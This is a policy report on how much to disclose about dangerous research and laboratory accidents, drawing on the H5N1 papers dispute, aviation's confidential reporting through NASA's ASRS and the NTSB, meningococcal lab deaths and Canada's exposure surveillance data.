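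In February WHO brought 22 people to Geneva, including some of the researchers and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read the full and redacted papers under tight security, and most of the case for redaction failed on practical grounds. The experimental methods were familiar, so a knowledgeable scientist could probably work out what was missing. The people who most needed the details were tracking the virus in many countries, and there was no system for choosing who should receive the information, sending it to them and keeping it confidential. It was also unclear who would run such a system and under which country's law. The participants agreed that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers, though such a system might be needed in future. They also wanted the pause to continue until authorities had settled the safety conditions for further work.

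The American request to hide the findings from countries whose laboratories had supplied the viruses also looked unfair. WHO's members had only just agreed, after years of negotiation, that countries sharing influenza viruses should share in the benefits.

The board met again on March 29 and 30, in closed session. It considered revised manuscripts and unpublished data on the virus in the field, and received a classified security briefing. This time it recommended unanimously that Kawaoka's paper be published in full, and voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications.

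The majority thought the revised papers did not describe a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets, and that knowing the mutations would help people monitoring bird flu recognise a dangerous change. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's viruses appeared as dangerous as their parent strain and that his paper would help an attacker in the near term. They also doubted the benefit, because they thought existing surveillance could not detect such a virus before it spread and that the people doing it might waste effort looking for the wrong mutations.

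Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, accepted the advice in April. In *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* (2012), he wrote that he and the health secretary agreed with publication in full, and that the Dutch government was conducting its own review. Dutch officials required Fouchier's team to get an export licence before publishing, according to The Trench's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*. Kawaoka's paper appeared on May 2 and Fouchier's on June 22, according to the National Academies' timeline.

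The original worry was not foolish. The majority changed its mind partly because the researchers had clarified their results, and it still wanted Fouchier to leave out any information that would let somebody build a virus with both properties. It also urged the government to develop a fast, secure way to share sensitive findings. Outsiders can't fully judge the reversal, because part of the evidence was classified.

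They can still judge much of it. The board published its members' names, its vote and the minority's reasons without publishing the experiments. HHS later kept the names and reasoning of its own review panel private, but the bird flu dispute shows that it could have released much more without describing any dangerous method.

The dispute also showed that secrecy works badly when it is attempted only after the research is done. By December 2011 the experiments were finished, the viruses existed and Fouchier had spoken about them in public. Over the following months, anyone who followed the news could learn which results the US government considered too dangerous to publish. The board wanted agencies to identify such problems early in the research. Under a federal policy issued on March 29, 2012, agencies were to review proposals and agree with researchers on how to communicate the results.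 If nothing else reduced the risk enough, an agency could ask for voluntary redaction, classify the research or stop funding it.

### Between publishing and withholding

Several groups have since looked for options between full publication and complete secrecy. The Meselson Center's working paper sets out a procedure for the center's own research, which is analysis rather than laboratory work. Project leaders answer a short set of questions before the work starts, while it is under way and at the end. They score the probability and impact of misuse on five-point scales, and the scores determine the project's risk category. Most projects go ahead unchanged. Riskier ones may have to omit methods or data, and in rare cases the center would stop the work. An independent group checks the judgements, but the system relies heavily on researchers' reports about their own work.

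David Gillum, who has worked in biosafety for more than 30 years, argues for a similar check in *Better Biosecurity for the Bioeconomy* (Issues in Science and Technology). He wants someone to ask about dual uses before researchers release their results, because a harmless-looking finding in one bacterium may suggest something worse in its relatives. The U.S. Government moves a little way in this direction in its July 2026 policy. It suggests that journals could review papers on potentially dangerous gain-of-function research more strictly than usual, but leaves the decision to them.

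Publicising a dangerous idea is sometimes the best way to handle it. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating "mirror" bacteria, which would be built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary cells. Such bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants. Some of the scientists had been working towards mirror cells. The group published a long technical report alongside the warning and asked for a wide discussion.

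This was an idea hazard, and the scientists spread it deliberately, for good reasons. They thought that mirror bacteria were at least a decade away and would take a large investment, so a terrorist could do nothing with the warning. Those who could act on it were the scientists and funders who might otherwise have built the bacteria with good intentions. Privately warning a few laboratories would have missed those who took up the work later. The federal policy of July 2026 now counts the creation of mirror organisms among the outcomes that can disqualify research from federal funding. Such a rule would be hard to write, and harder to enforce, if the danger were secret.

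In other cases the idea can be public while the data stay restricted. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check customers' orders for dangerous sequences. In October 2025 researchers led by a team at Microsoft reported, also in *Science*, that AI protein-design tools could produce versions of dangerous proteins that some of this software missed. They had warned the industry privately, and companies had improved their software before the paper came out. The paper describes the problem and the repair, while a nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, holds the sensitive data and code. It vets people who ask for them and sets stricter conditions for the more hazardous material, an arrangement known as tiered access.

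The participants in Geneva had discussed a similar arrangement for the bird flu papers and judged it impossible to set up quickly. It was easier for DNA screening, where the main legitimate users are a fairly small industry and the researchers had months to prepare. The bird flu data had to reach public health laboratories in many countries quickly. Tiered access also lets a private organisation decide who counts as legitimate, and a scientist in a poor country who has few contacts may find it harder to prove their legitimacy than one at a famous university.

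Developers of AI models make similar choices when they test whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon. They mostly decide for themselves how much to disclose, because the July 2026 policy does not generally ban purely computational research and the White House only promises a group to monitor AI's overlap with biology. The largest developers usually publish a "system card" with each major model, which summarises the tests and results, and withhold the most sensitive questions and answers. This is sensible because the public can use the scores to gauge the risk without seeing detailed correct answers, which could themselves be hazardous. But outsiders who see only the scores can't check whether the tests were hard enough, and attackers can use high scores to choose a model. Giving independent testers the full material would help with the first problem but not the second.

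### What the arguments cover

The security arguments justify secrecy for some of the information that laboratories and governments now keep private, and fail for much of the rest.

| Information | What an attacker could gain | Secrecy the arguments support |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Usually nothing, sometimes a current security fault or the location of an agent | Removing those details, or delaying the report until the fault is fixed |
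| Which site holds what | A choice of targets | The full inventory and all security measures |
| Reviews of proposed experiments | Possibly a method, or a hint about what reviewers fear | The method, and occasionally the reasons |
| Scientific results | In a few cases, a missing piece of knowledge | Tiered access or omission for those few |
| Pandemic warnings and plans | Usually little | Only specific weaknesses in defences |

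The difficult cases are documents that mix information of public interest with details that could help a thief. From an incident report, a thief could learn that a site holds an unusual strain it has never published anything about. Officials could leave out the strain and still let the public read about the accident, and they could name the site if it had already made its work public. This takes some judgement and staff time, but federal officials already make such judgements when they release inspection reports.

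Publishing a national count of needlestick injuries is easy to justify. Lewis and colleagues suggest asking whether a piece of information adds significantly to anyone's capacity to do harm, and a count adds nothing because it identifies no site, microbe or method. The same is true of a breakdown by cause, or of the number of proposals that reviewers refused. The 2002 act leaves agencies free to publish such statistics. A security official who wants to withhold them needs some other reason. The most serious one, which is unrelated to terrorism, is that workers might stop reporting their accidents if they expected the public to read about them.

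## The case for confidential reporting, and how aviation does it

The person who made a mistake often knows more about it than anyone else. In the invented needlestick case, only the technician and her supervisor can report that the restraining device was broken, and the supervisor is reluctant to. If the technician could lose her job for an honest account, she will probably leave out the useful parts or say nothing. Supporters of confidential reporting conclude that safety depends more on protecting the person who reports than on publishing the report.

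Civil aviation is the favourite example of advocates of confidential reporting. American airlines went almost 16 years without a major crash, from February 2009 to January 2025, and pilots have been able to report their errors in confidence since 1976. Better aircraft and training also deserve much of the credit for that record. Aviation is also more open than some of its admirers suggest, because confidentiality mainly covers near misses, while a government board investigates accidents in public.

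### Punishing recklessness but not mistakes

Confidential reporting in aviation does not mean forgiving everything. In the 1990s the psychologist James Reason popularised the idea of a just culture as an alternative to blaming everybody or nobody. A manager who follows it asks whether the person meant harm or knowingly took an unreasonable risk. If neither is true, the manager asks whether someone else with the same training could easily have made the same mistake. If so, punishing this person leaves the causes of the mistake in place.

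GAO's 2010 study of safety reporting describes such a trap in Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals. A painkiller and a potentially dangerous drug came in nearly identical packaging. Disciplining whoever mixed them up would have left the packaging unchanged, so someone else could have made the same mistake.

Shortcuts that everybody takes, such as balancing centrifuge tubes by eye, are harder to judge. That shortcut probably caused the explosion that Vijayan heard about. In a just culture, the last person to use the centrifuge would not be blamed, and the senior staff would have to explain why they taught the shortcut. Anyone who kept balancing tubes by eye after the explosion would have a much weaker excuse.

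Denmark offers some of the best evidence that protecting people who report errors increases reporting. Danish air traffic controllers used to risk punishment if they reported their own errors, and newspapers could obtain the reports. In 2001 parliament made reporting compulsory, protected controllers from punishment for errors they reported, and made it an offence to disclose the reports. Controllers filed about 15 reports in the year before the change and more than 900 in the year after. Because the law changed several things at once, it is unclear how much of the increase came from confidentiality. The figures also don't show that flying became safer, though an authority can learn very little from 15 reports a year.

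### A near miss that stayed inside one airline

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles Airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet too early. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had misunderstood the same clearance at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain.

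That crew flew for United Airlines. The Flight Safety Foundation recounts that they discovered how close they had come only after landing, and told their company, which issued a cautionary notice. TWA's pilots never saw it, because airlines had no system for passing such warnings to one another.

United's crew was honest about the near miss and the airline warned its own pilots, but that was not enough. National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigators concluded that the crash might not have happened if earlier crews' reports had reached other airlines. A similar loss of information preceded the deaths of two microbiologists in 2000, though in that case nobody had reported the 14 earlier meningitis infections.

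### Why pilots write to NASA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying in the United States, started a reporting programme in May 1975 but received few reports. The FAA recognised that people would be less likely to trust the programme because the agency could suspend pilots' licences, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, published by AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. In April 1976 the space agency NASA, which had expertise in human error and no power to punish pilots, took over the programme. It is now called the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), and the FAA still pays for it.

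Suppose an airline captain misreads an instruction and descends below her assigned altitude. Nobody is hurt. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out what happens if she reports it:

1. She describes the incident in her own words on a form, which she sends online or by post.
2. Two analysts, typically former pilots, controllers or mechanics, screen the report within five working days. If it describes a continuing hazard, such as a confusing chart, they can send an alert to whoever is able to fix it, without identifying her.
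3. An analyst may telephone her with questions. An anonymous system could not do this.
4. NASA cuts off the strip with her name and address, stamps the date on it and sends it back to her as proof that she reported.
5. Analysts remove other identifying details, code the report and put it in a database that anyone can search. NASA then destroys the original, so there is nothing left for a court to demand.

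Meanwhile, the FAA may learn of the error from its radar records. It can open a case and formally find that she broke a rule. But it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

- She broke the rule inadvertently.
- The case involves no crime, no accident and no sign that she is unqualified to fly.
- The FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
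- She can prove that she sent the report within 10 days of the incident, or of the date when she became aware of it or should have.

The waiver is narrower than the word "immunity" suggests. The finding stays on her record, so she couldn't use the waiver again for five years. The waiver also binds only the FAA, so her employer could still discipline her. The FAA says it may not ask NASA who she is, and NASA may not tell it. But NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached.

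NASA received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,846 in February 2026. By April 2026, when the system turned 50, the total had passed 2.3 million, and NASA had issued more than 8,150 alerts. Some reports lead to minor fixes. After one, Los Angeles airport agreed to repaint and enlarge a faded "X" that marked closed pavement and move it closer to the runway. Reports also contributed to the rule that bars cockpit crews from non-essential conversation during critical stages of a flight.

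NASA admits that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. GAO found that experts in aviation, nuclear power and health care believed their reporting systems had improved safety, but that few formal evaluations existed. The growing number of reports shows that people trust the system, which is necessary for learning but doesn't prove that the system has made flying safer.

Trust also varies by job. More than half of the February 2026 reports came from airline and air-taxi pilots, and only 260, or 3%, came from mechanics. FAA officials told GAO that maintenance had a strongly punitive culture, and that workers assumed breaking a rule on a supervisor's orders was not unsafe and did not need to be reported. A laboratory technician's position is probably more like a mechanic's than a captain's.

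Courts can also override confidentiality. Many airlines run their own reporting programmes, in which a panel from the airline, the union and the FAA reviews each report. After courts forced the disclosure of some of these reports, four major airlines withdrew from one such programme, though they later returned.

### The public half

The NTSB investigates accidents. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, its chairwoman, Homendy (2026), described it as an independent agency that Congress has charged with establishing the facts and probable cause of every civil aviation accident in the country. Because the FAA regulates airlines and the NTSB does not, the NTSB can criticise the FAA without criticising itself. But it can't fine anyone or change a rule, so it has to rely on recommendations and publicity.

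The board puts interview transcripts, photographs and test results in a public docket, sometimes questions witnesses at a televised hearing, and debates its conclusions in an open meeting. Its final report names the airline, the manufacturer and the airport.

Congress barred the use of any part of that report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Under the board's rules, lawyers can use its investigators' factual reports but not its analysis or its statement of probable cause. Investigators may testify about what they found but may not give opinions. Bereaved families can still sue and win, but they must prove the cause with their own experts. Airlines, manufacturers and unions supply technical staff to the investigation, while lawyers and insurers may not take part. The board also publishes transcripts of cockpit recordings but not the audio.

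These rules protect candour while still letting the public learn what went wrong, at which company, and what the board wants changed. Select agent laboratories have nearly the reverse arrangement, in which the public can't read what happened or where, but the institution and sometimes the worker still face penalties if the report reveals a violation.

### The survey NASA kept to itself

Confidential reports can show that a hazard exists but not how common it is, because people choose whether to file them, partly to obtain the waiver. NASA tried to fill this gap with a telephone survey. Between 2001 and 2004 its contractor interviewed about 24,000 pilots and asked how often they had recently experienced events such as bird strikes, near collisions and runway mix-ups.

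NASA published no results. The Associated Press requested the data under FOIA, and NASA refused in 2007 after more than a year of delay. An official wrote that releasing the data could affect public confidence in the airlines and their commercial welfare. A person familiar with the results told the Associated Press that some events were happening at least twice as often as other government monitoring showed.

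The refusal caused an outcry in Congress. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, disowned the reasoning, and on December 31, 2007 the agency released part of the data, altered to protect the pilots' identities. A National Research Council committee later found problems with the survey's methods and advised against using the published data to estimate rates or trends. The alarming numbers may well have been wrong, but that was not NASA's reason for refusing, and outside statisticians could examine the flaws only after the data came out.

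NASA had a good reason to protect the pilots, who had spoken on condition that nobody would identify them, but it also used confidentiality to try to shield the airlines from their customers' reactions. It had run the ASRS for three decades and published thousands of pilots' accounts without naming the pilots, so it knew how to protect them without withholding what they reported. Any institution that collects confidential reports will be tempted to withhold the findings as well as the names.

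### Fifteen thousand close encounters

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. Six weeks later the NTSB published an analysis of data that the FAA already had. Michigan Public (2025) reported that between October 2021 and December 2024, the airport handled 944,179 commercial flights, and airliners and helicopters came close to each other 15,214 times, or about 13 times a day. In 85 of these cases, about one every two weeks, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically.

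The FAA had not added up the near collisions, which officials reviewed case by case, according to Gizmodo. The NTSB found no evidence that the FAA had carried out its required annual reviews of helicopter routes. Air traffic controllers at the airport and helicopter operators had raised concerns about known areas of conflict, but the FAA had not acted on their recommendations (NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*). The Army took little part in safety reporting and had no programme for monitoring the flight data of helicopters near major airports.

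People did speak up, so protecting them more strongly would have made little difference, except perhaps in the Army. The FAA had the reports, but nobody made it respond to them. Some of the evidence was public, since the ASRS database included pilots' accounts of close calls with helicopters at the airport. But readers would have had to look for those accounts, and a handful of anonymous stories is less persuasive than a count of all the close calls.

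Publishing the count in 2023 might have prevented the crash. A figure like 85 is easy to understand, and members of Congress use that airport every week. The FAA restricted helicopter traffic near the airport after the crash, and within days of the board's analysis it permanently closed the stretch of route where the collision happened. But the 67 deaths had made the problem urgent, and the same figures might have drawn much less attention before the crash.

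Full publicity has not solved everything since. It lets outsiders see that a repair is overdue, but somebody with authority still has to make it. The board held a three-day public hearing in the summer of 2025 and released its final report in February 2026. In October 2026 the Army's own report cited inadequate training and monitoring, among other failures (Daleo, 2026, *Army Report Highlights Failures Leading Up to Fatal D.C. Collision*). A month later a National Academies committee found that hazardous gaps remained, including an unresolved conflict over altitude requirements on the routes (AIN, 2026, *Task Group*).

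### What GAO advised for laboratories

GAO studied reporting systems in aviation, nuclear power and VA hospitals between 2008 and 2010 to see what laboratories could learn from them. Nuclear workers had no confidentiality inside their own plants, and VA staff could report either to their hospital's patient safety manager or to NASA.

The VA's experience complicates the case for an outside recipient. Annual reports to its internal system rose from 300 in 2000 to 108,000 in 2008, while NASA received roughly one for every thousand filed internally. The VA closed the NASA option in 2009 to save money. Staff seem to have trusted the internal system because nurses and doctors joined the teams that analysed reports and saw that they usually led to a new procedure rather than a punishment. One hospital held more than 100 small meetings to introduce the system, and some hospitals gave a plate of cookies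 for the best report of the month. GAO still saw value in the outside option as a safety valve for people who could not report to their own hospital.

GAO advised Congress that any national reporting system for laboratories should be voluntary and open to everyone who works in them, including cleaners and security guards. Workers should be able to describe events in their own words, online or by post, and choose whether to report internally or externally. The system would need strong confidentiality and a central body to remove identifying details and circulate the lessons.

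It also recommended that the select agent programme, whose reports are compulsory, accept reports of lesser events and hazards, offer limited immunity to those who report, and do more to share lessons and identify laboratories that never report. The Department of Health and Human Services rejected the first two ideas. It thought about 130 reports a year gave it enough information, and said it had no legal authority to offer immunity and knew of no analysis showing that immunity worked.

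GAO answered that the law sets only maximum fines, so the department could impose a smaller fine on a laboratory that had reported properly. That seems right, but a smaller fine offers much less than the FAA's promise, and it would reward the institution rather than the person deciding whether to speak up, who is usually a technician.

The department also doubted that a national system was worth the cost. It argued that the select agent programme and the NIH already had enough data if they combined it, and that free-form accounts would produce unintelligible reports and unreliable statistics. The complaint about statistics is fair, but nobody uses the ASRS to measure rates. A NASA specialist told GAO that tightly structured forms produce poorer information because they capture only what their designers thought to ask.

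In 2010 the department opened its inspector general's hotline to anonymous reports about select agents and offered it as an alternative. The hotline still receives only a handful of these reports a year, so it has not become a system like the ASRS.

### How far the comparison holds

| | Civil aviation | American laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Main regulator | The FAA | Several agencies with partial powers, and none for some work |
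| Number of sites | Known | Unknown |
| Evidence of an error | Radar, flight recorders, a second pilot, controllers | Often only the worker's memory |
| Who represents workers | Strong pilots' unions | Usually nobody |
| Who investigates accidents | The NTSB | The institution, sometimes with its regulator |

The most important difference between aviation and laboratories is how much evidence an error leaves. A captain who strays from her altitude knows that the FAA may already have seen it on radar, so it is worth the small effort of sending a form that may protect her from a penalty. A researcher who pricks a finger alone at night can be fairly sure that nobody will find out unless she reports it, so a promise not to punish her gives her little reason to do so.

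The waiver is also aimed at a threat that few laboratory workers face, which is having a personal licence suspended by the regulator, as a pilot can. A graduate student has no such licence and worries instead about her supervisor's opinion, her next reference letter or the laboratory's grant. A federal agency can't waive any of those. She would need a ban on retaliation by the university and the funder, and her report would have to go to someone who never tells either of them her name.

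It is also harder to keep laboratory staff anonymous. Thousands of pilots fly the same types of aircraft into the same airports, but only a few laboratories may be doing a given experiment with a given microbe. GAO described a university that posted incident reports online with identifying details removed, but colleagues could often work out who was involved from the pathogen and the procedure. To prevent this, analysts would have to leave out some of the science or describe it vaguely, which would make the lessons less useful.

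After the CDC gave Congress confidential details of select agent incidents, information about specific institutions reached the press. The CDC then began removing names from the reports it sent Congress, and set up a controlled-access reading room for anyone with a special need to see more. This may have reassured laboratories, but it made it harder for legislators to notice a site with repeated failures.

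Confidential reporting could be dangerous if it replaced ordinary reporting. A pilot can wait nine days before writing to NASA, but a worker exposed to a dangerous virus needs treatment within hours, and if she is infectious, so do the people around her. She would still have to call the clinic, whether or not she also filed a confidential report. The confidential report would be most useful for what she is least likely to tell the safety office, such as that a device was broken or that she was in the tenth hour of her shift.

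The lack of an independent investigator for laboratory accidents is a more serious problem. Aviation can keep near-miss reports confidential because accidents are hard to hide and a separate body publishes their causes. Laboratory infections can go unrecognised, and when they are discovered, the institution normally writes its own account of the cause. If laboratories adopted confidential reporting without independent investigation, the public would learn less about their accidents, including the worst ones, than it does about plane crashes. Most of the learning does come from near misses, but people living near a laboratory have less interest in them than in infections and escapes.

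### Proposals for a national system

Officials have been recommending a laboratory reporting system for at least 17 years. In 2009 a federal task force led by the health and agriculture departments proposed a voluntary, non-punitive system and mentioned the ASRS as a possible model. Bills in both houses of Congress would have created it, but they did not pass, and GAO eventually closed its advice to Congress as "not implemented".

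GAO counted its recommendations to the select agent programme as implemented, but its explanation mentions only workshops, an analysis of the reports, and a plan to work with a Canadian centre in 2012 to pilot an international database of exposures and infections. It does not mention limited immunity. After several accidents in federal laboratories in 2014, government review panels again recommended a voluntary and non-punitive system, this time with anonymous reports, but no national system followed.

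The NIH's draft policy of August 2026 comes closest to aviation's system, with its proposed center for voluntary reports of near misses. The NIH promises not to punish anyone over these reports but makes an exception for infections and environmental releases, much as the FAA refuses to waive penalties after an accident.

The FAA's experience in 1975 raises two concerns about the plan. The first is that the NIH would receive the reports, and it also pays for much of the research and can withdraw the money. Like the FAA then, it is promising not to use information against people whose careers depend on it, and the FAA found that few pilots would report. The second is that institutions would do the reporting, so a worker's account would first pass through the supervisor and the safety office. As GAO pointed out, each person in such a chain decides whether the event is worth passing on and retells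 it in their own way.

Both are fairly easy to change before the policy becomes final. Another agency, or NASA itself, could run the center under contract, as NASA did for the VA and still does for railways. Workers could report to it directly, including researchers without NIH money, which would extend it to the privately funded laboratories that the rest of the draft leaves out. Creating an independent investigator for laboratory accidents would be harder, because it would probably need an act of Congress.

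## The case for public disclosure

Through confidential reporting, other laboratories can learn from an accident without the people who live near the site being told. Supporters of public disclosure want those neighbours to know too, along with taxpayers, journalists and legislators. They argue that people who bear a risk are entitled to know about it, that agencies need an outside check when they both fund and oversee research, that publicizing accidents prevents others, and that openness earns trust.

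Advocates of disclosure give different reasons for it. The journalist Alison Young, who worked on USA Today's 2015 investigation and wrote *Pandora's Gamble* (2023), argues that laboratories largely police themselves and that secrecy keeps the public from judging how well they do it. In *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*, a Chatham House paper, Ross and Harper (2023) emphasize prevention most and call transparency "vital for learning lessons". In *Reporting all biosafety errors could improve labs worldwide*, the American biosafety and biosecurity specialists Gillum, Vogel and Moritz say they think more open reporting would reduce accidents and could also improve public trust.

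These aims require different disclosures. A neighbour or a watchdog needs the laboratory's name, while a technician in another country who wants to avoid the same accident needs to know only what went wrong.

### People who bear the risk

In 1973 a technician at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine caught smallpox. She worked on lung disease but often went to the pox laboratory to use equipment, and sometimes stood close to a colleague who was harvesting the virus. Ross and Harper recount that two people visiting a relative in the hospital bed next to hers caught smallpox and died. They had no connection with the laboratory and no say in its work.

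One argument for disclosure is that people who live near a laboratory are entitled to know about its accidents, because they have not accepted the risks as a virologist who works there usually has. Knowing about an accident may not make them much safer, since they can't inspect an air filter themselves. But they can ask at a public hearing why the university hasn't replaced a faulty one, or tell their doctor what the laboratory works on if they develop a strange fever.

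The entitlement claim is much stronger for microbes that spread between people. Tularemia does not, so the technician's needlestick in the invented case endangers almost nobody but her. An accident with SARS or a transmissible flu virus could endanger people on other continents. The 2002 act exempts notifications of both kinds of accident from release. A rule requiring the laboratory to be named after any serious exposure to a microbe that spreads between people, with other accidents reported only in the yearly totals, would satisfy most of the claim with far fewer disclosures.

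### Agencies that oversee what they fund

The NIH oversees the safety of research that it also funds, and The Intercept found no case in the incident records where the NIH withdrew money over a violation. In *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority to Safeguard U.S. Leadership*, a white paper from a policy centre at Texas A&M, Snyder, Epstein and colleagues (2025) warn of "perceived or actual conflicts of interest" when funders lead the oversight. The CDC also has a stake, because it both runs laboratories and helps to regulate them. Gillum and colleagues list two accidents at the CDC in 2014, one with possibly live anthrax and one that may have exposed a technician to Ebola.

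Snyder and colleagues also cite a survey that suggests officials are missing risky work. Of 368 biosafety and biosecurity professionals at federally funded institutions, 53 (14%) said that their workplace did research that might generate enhanced pandemic pathogens. Funding agencies referred four projects for departmental review over about seven years. Snyder and colleagues think the 14% is probably too high, because several respondents may share an employer and some may have misunderstood the definition. But the overestimate would have to be very large to explain the difference between the survey result and the number of referrals.

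Wolinetz (2024), a former NIH policy official, told a Senate committee that American oversight of pathogen research was imperfect but arguably the most rigorous in the world, and that each policy had taken years to develop and drawn on outside advice. She may be right about the rules, but outsiders can't tell how rigorously officials apply them without seeing the decisions, which is why GAO asked HHS to publish the outcomes of its reviews.

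Publication increases the number of people who might notice that something is wrong, including people with no professional reason to overlook it. Without it, GAO's auditors can still read confidential files and Congress can demand them, but somebody has to think of asking, and at Texas A&M that was a campaigner rather than an official.

### Two deaths and fourteen earlier infections

People who argue that publishing accidents prevents others usually cite the deaths of two microbiologists from meningococcal disease in 2000. CDC's *Laboratory-Acquired Meningococcal Disease* (2002) describes both cases. An Alabama hospital microbiologist, aged 35, prepared a slide and cultures from a patient's samples. Co-workers said the laboratory drew material from blood culture bottles on the open bench, without routinely using masks or safety cabinets. Three days later the microbiologist fell ill, left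 the emergency department with a prescription for oral antibiotics, and died the next day. In December a microbiologist at Michigan's state laboratory, aged 52, died a day after falling ill. In both cases, genetic tests could not distinguish the microbiologist's strain from one that he or she had handled at work.

The CDC then asked members of professional email lists about similar cases and heard of 14 more worldwide over the previous 15 years. It counted eight deaths among all 16 cases, including the two microbiologists, so six of the 14 died, not eight as GAO later wrote. In 15 of the 16 cases, the laboratory had reportedly not used a safety cabinet for the work.

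The CDC also estimated how often microbiologists who handle the bacterium fall ill. American laboratories grow it from about 3,000 patients' samples a year. If three microbiologists handle each sample, about 9,000 are exposed annually. Six American cases in five years then gives a rate of 13 per 100,000 microbiologists a year, compared with about 0.2 per 100,000 among adults of similar age. The estimate is uncertain, with a wide range of 5 to 29, and it falls to 7 without the three cases from 2000. It may also be too low, because it counts a microbiologist who handles ten samples as ten people. But errors of this kind are unlikely to explain a 65-fold difference.

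Individual cases had been in print for years, but the pattern became visible only when somebody collected them and divided the total by the number of people doing the work. In 1991 CDC's *Laboratory-Acquired Meningococcemia* described the deaths of two hospital laboratory workers in California and Massachusetts in 1988, and concluded that such workers "probably are not at increased risk" if they followed standard practice. The California worker's husband had told the ambulance crew that she had had a mishap about a week earlier with an organism that causes meningitis. Her laboratory had no report of a mishap, and her colleagues couldn't remember one.

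The knowledge could have helped doctors as well as microbiologists. The Massachusetts worker's employee clinic diagnosed a viral illness and sent her home the day before she died, much as the Alabama hospital did 12 years later. A doctor who had read that microbiologists were catching this disease might have started treatment sooner, though it progresses so fast that either patient might still have died.

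Even after 2002, the warning did not reach every laboratory. The full study, *Assessing the risk of laboratory-acquired meningococcal disease*, appeared in a journal in 2005 and recommended safety cabinets or extra respiratory protection. In January 2012 the CDC published stricter recommendations for handling the bacterium. Richard Din, whose San Francisco laboratory still handled it on open tabletops, died of meningococcal disease that April. Sheets, Harriman and colleagues (2014) found in *Fatal Meningococcal Disease in a Laboratory Worker* that staff there also relied on ordinary glasses to protect their eyes. His employer had not offered the recommended vaccine, although no vaccine then licensed in the United States covered his strain.

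GAO's judgement that earlier reports "might have" prevented the deaths in 2000 is therefore fair, but the evidence supports nothing firmer. The case also gives little support for naming laboratories, since the CDC called the hospitals only A and B and the lesson was just as useful. A supporter of confidential reporting could use the same deaths to argue for a national system that publishes only what went wrong.

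### Canada's yearly count

Canada has run a system roughly like this since December 2015. Any laboratory that works with microbes in Risk Group 2 or above, which covers most that cause human disease, needs a federal licence. The laboratory must report exposures to the Public Health Agency without delay and later send a follow-up report with the root causes and corrective actions. The agency publishes an annual analysis that gives the type of institution but does not name individual sites.

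Canada's surveillance system for laboratory exposures received 185 reports of all kinds in 2024 and confirmed 71 exposure incidents involving 132 people, according to Tran, Gauthier and colleagues (2025) in *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024*. One person had a confirmed laboratory-acquired infection with *Staphylococcus aureus*, and two had suspected laboratory-acquired infections. More than three-quarters of those exposed were technicians or technologists. The next largest group was students, half of whom had no laboratory experience.

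Institutions could give several causes for each incident. They cited human factors, such as a slip or a skipped step, in 62% of incidents, faulty or ignored written procedures in 38%, equipment in 34%, training in 32% and management in 28%. The descriptions are more useful than the percentages because they show that many exposures happened when staff opened or examined a culture plate on an open bench before they knew it held a dangerous microbe. *Neisseria meningitidis* was the most common microbe, with eight of the 75 identified.

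Balbontin and colleagues give the earlier rates, which, with the two latest years from Tran and colleagues, make a nine-year series.

| | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed exposure incidents per 1,000 licences | 51.5 | 46.4 | 94.4 | 61.2 | 39.0 | 42.8 | 37.2 | 61.5 | 67.5 |

Reported accidents have risen recently despite nine years of published lessons, although the 2024 rate was not statistically different from the average for 2016 to 2023. These figures can't show whether the lessons have reduced accidents. Tran and colleagues suggest that the rise reflects both a return to normal work after the pandemic and better reporting, which the agency has encouraged through webinars and inspections. They accept that some incidents go unreported and say that nobody can estimate how many.

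Other apparent trends may come from changes to the reporting form. Human factors grew from about 10% of the causes cited in the first years to about 25% later, but in March 2018 the agency added questions to its form that gave examples of human error. The severity ratings are also not independent, because institutions rate their own incidents. They judged 84% of those from 2016 to 2022 to be minor or negligible, which is plausible, since 753 of the 781 people exposed did not become infected.

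The rate is per licence, and a licence may cover a large hospital or a two-person laboratory. The agency doesn't collect workforce sizes, so it can't calculate a risk per worker. The rate also excludes exposures to patients' original samples and incidents in unlicensed laboratories. American select agent figures include many exposures from hospital laboratories testing patients, so comparing the two national totals would mean very little.

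Canada's system therefore helps a good deal with learning from incidents but does almost nothing for people who live near a laboratory. They can find out that hospitals reported 157 incidents per 1,000 licences in 2024, but not whether their local hospital reported any.

### What other countries ask for

Few countries have anything similar. In February 2026 GAO compared the published biosafety documents of ten G20 members with American guidance. On emergency and incident response, it rated the documents of Australia, Canada, the European Union, India and the United Kingdom comparable, those of China, Mexico and South Africa partly comparable, and those of Japan and the African Union not comparable. South Africa's documents, for example, tell laboratories to inform supervisors and health staff after an exposure, but GAO found nothing in them about notifying regulators or public authorities.

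A member could earn GAO's "comparable" rating for incidents without requiring laboratories to tell the government about them. GAO's standard had three parts: a written emergency plan, immediate notice to the occupational health provider, and a chain of notification that reaches the authorities. Matching two of the three was enough. The standard was based on the BMBL manual, an American text that is only advisory. GAO also did not examine whether countries enforce their rules, and its standard did not cover whether the reports are published.

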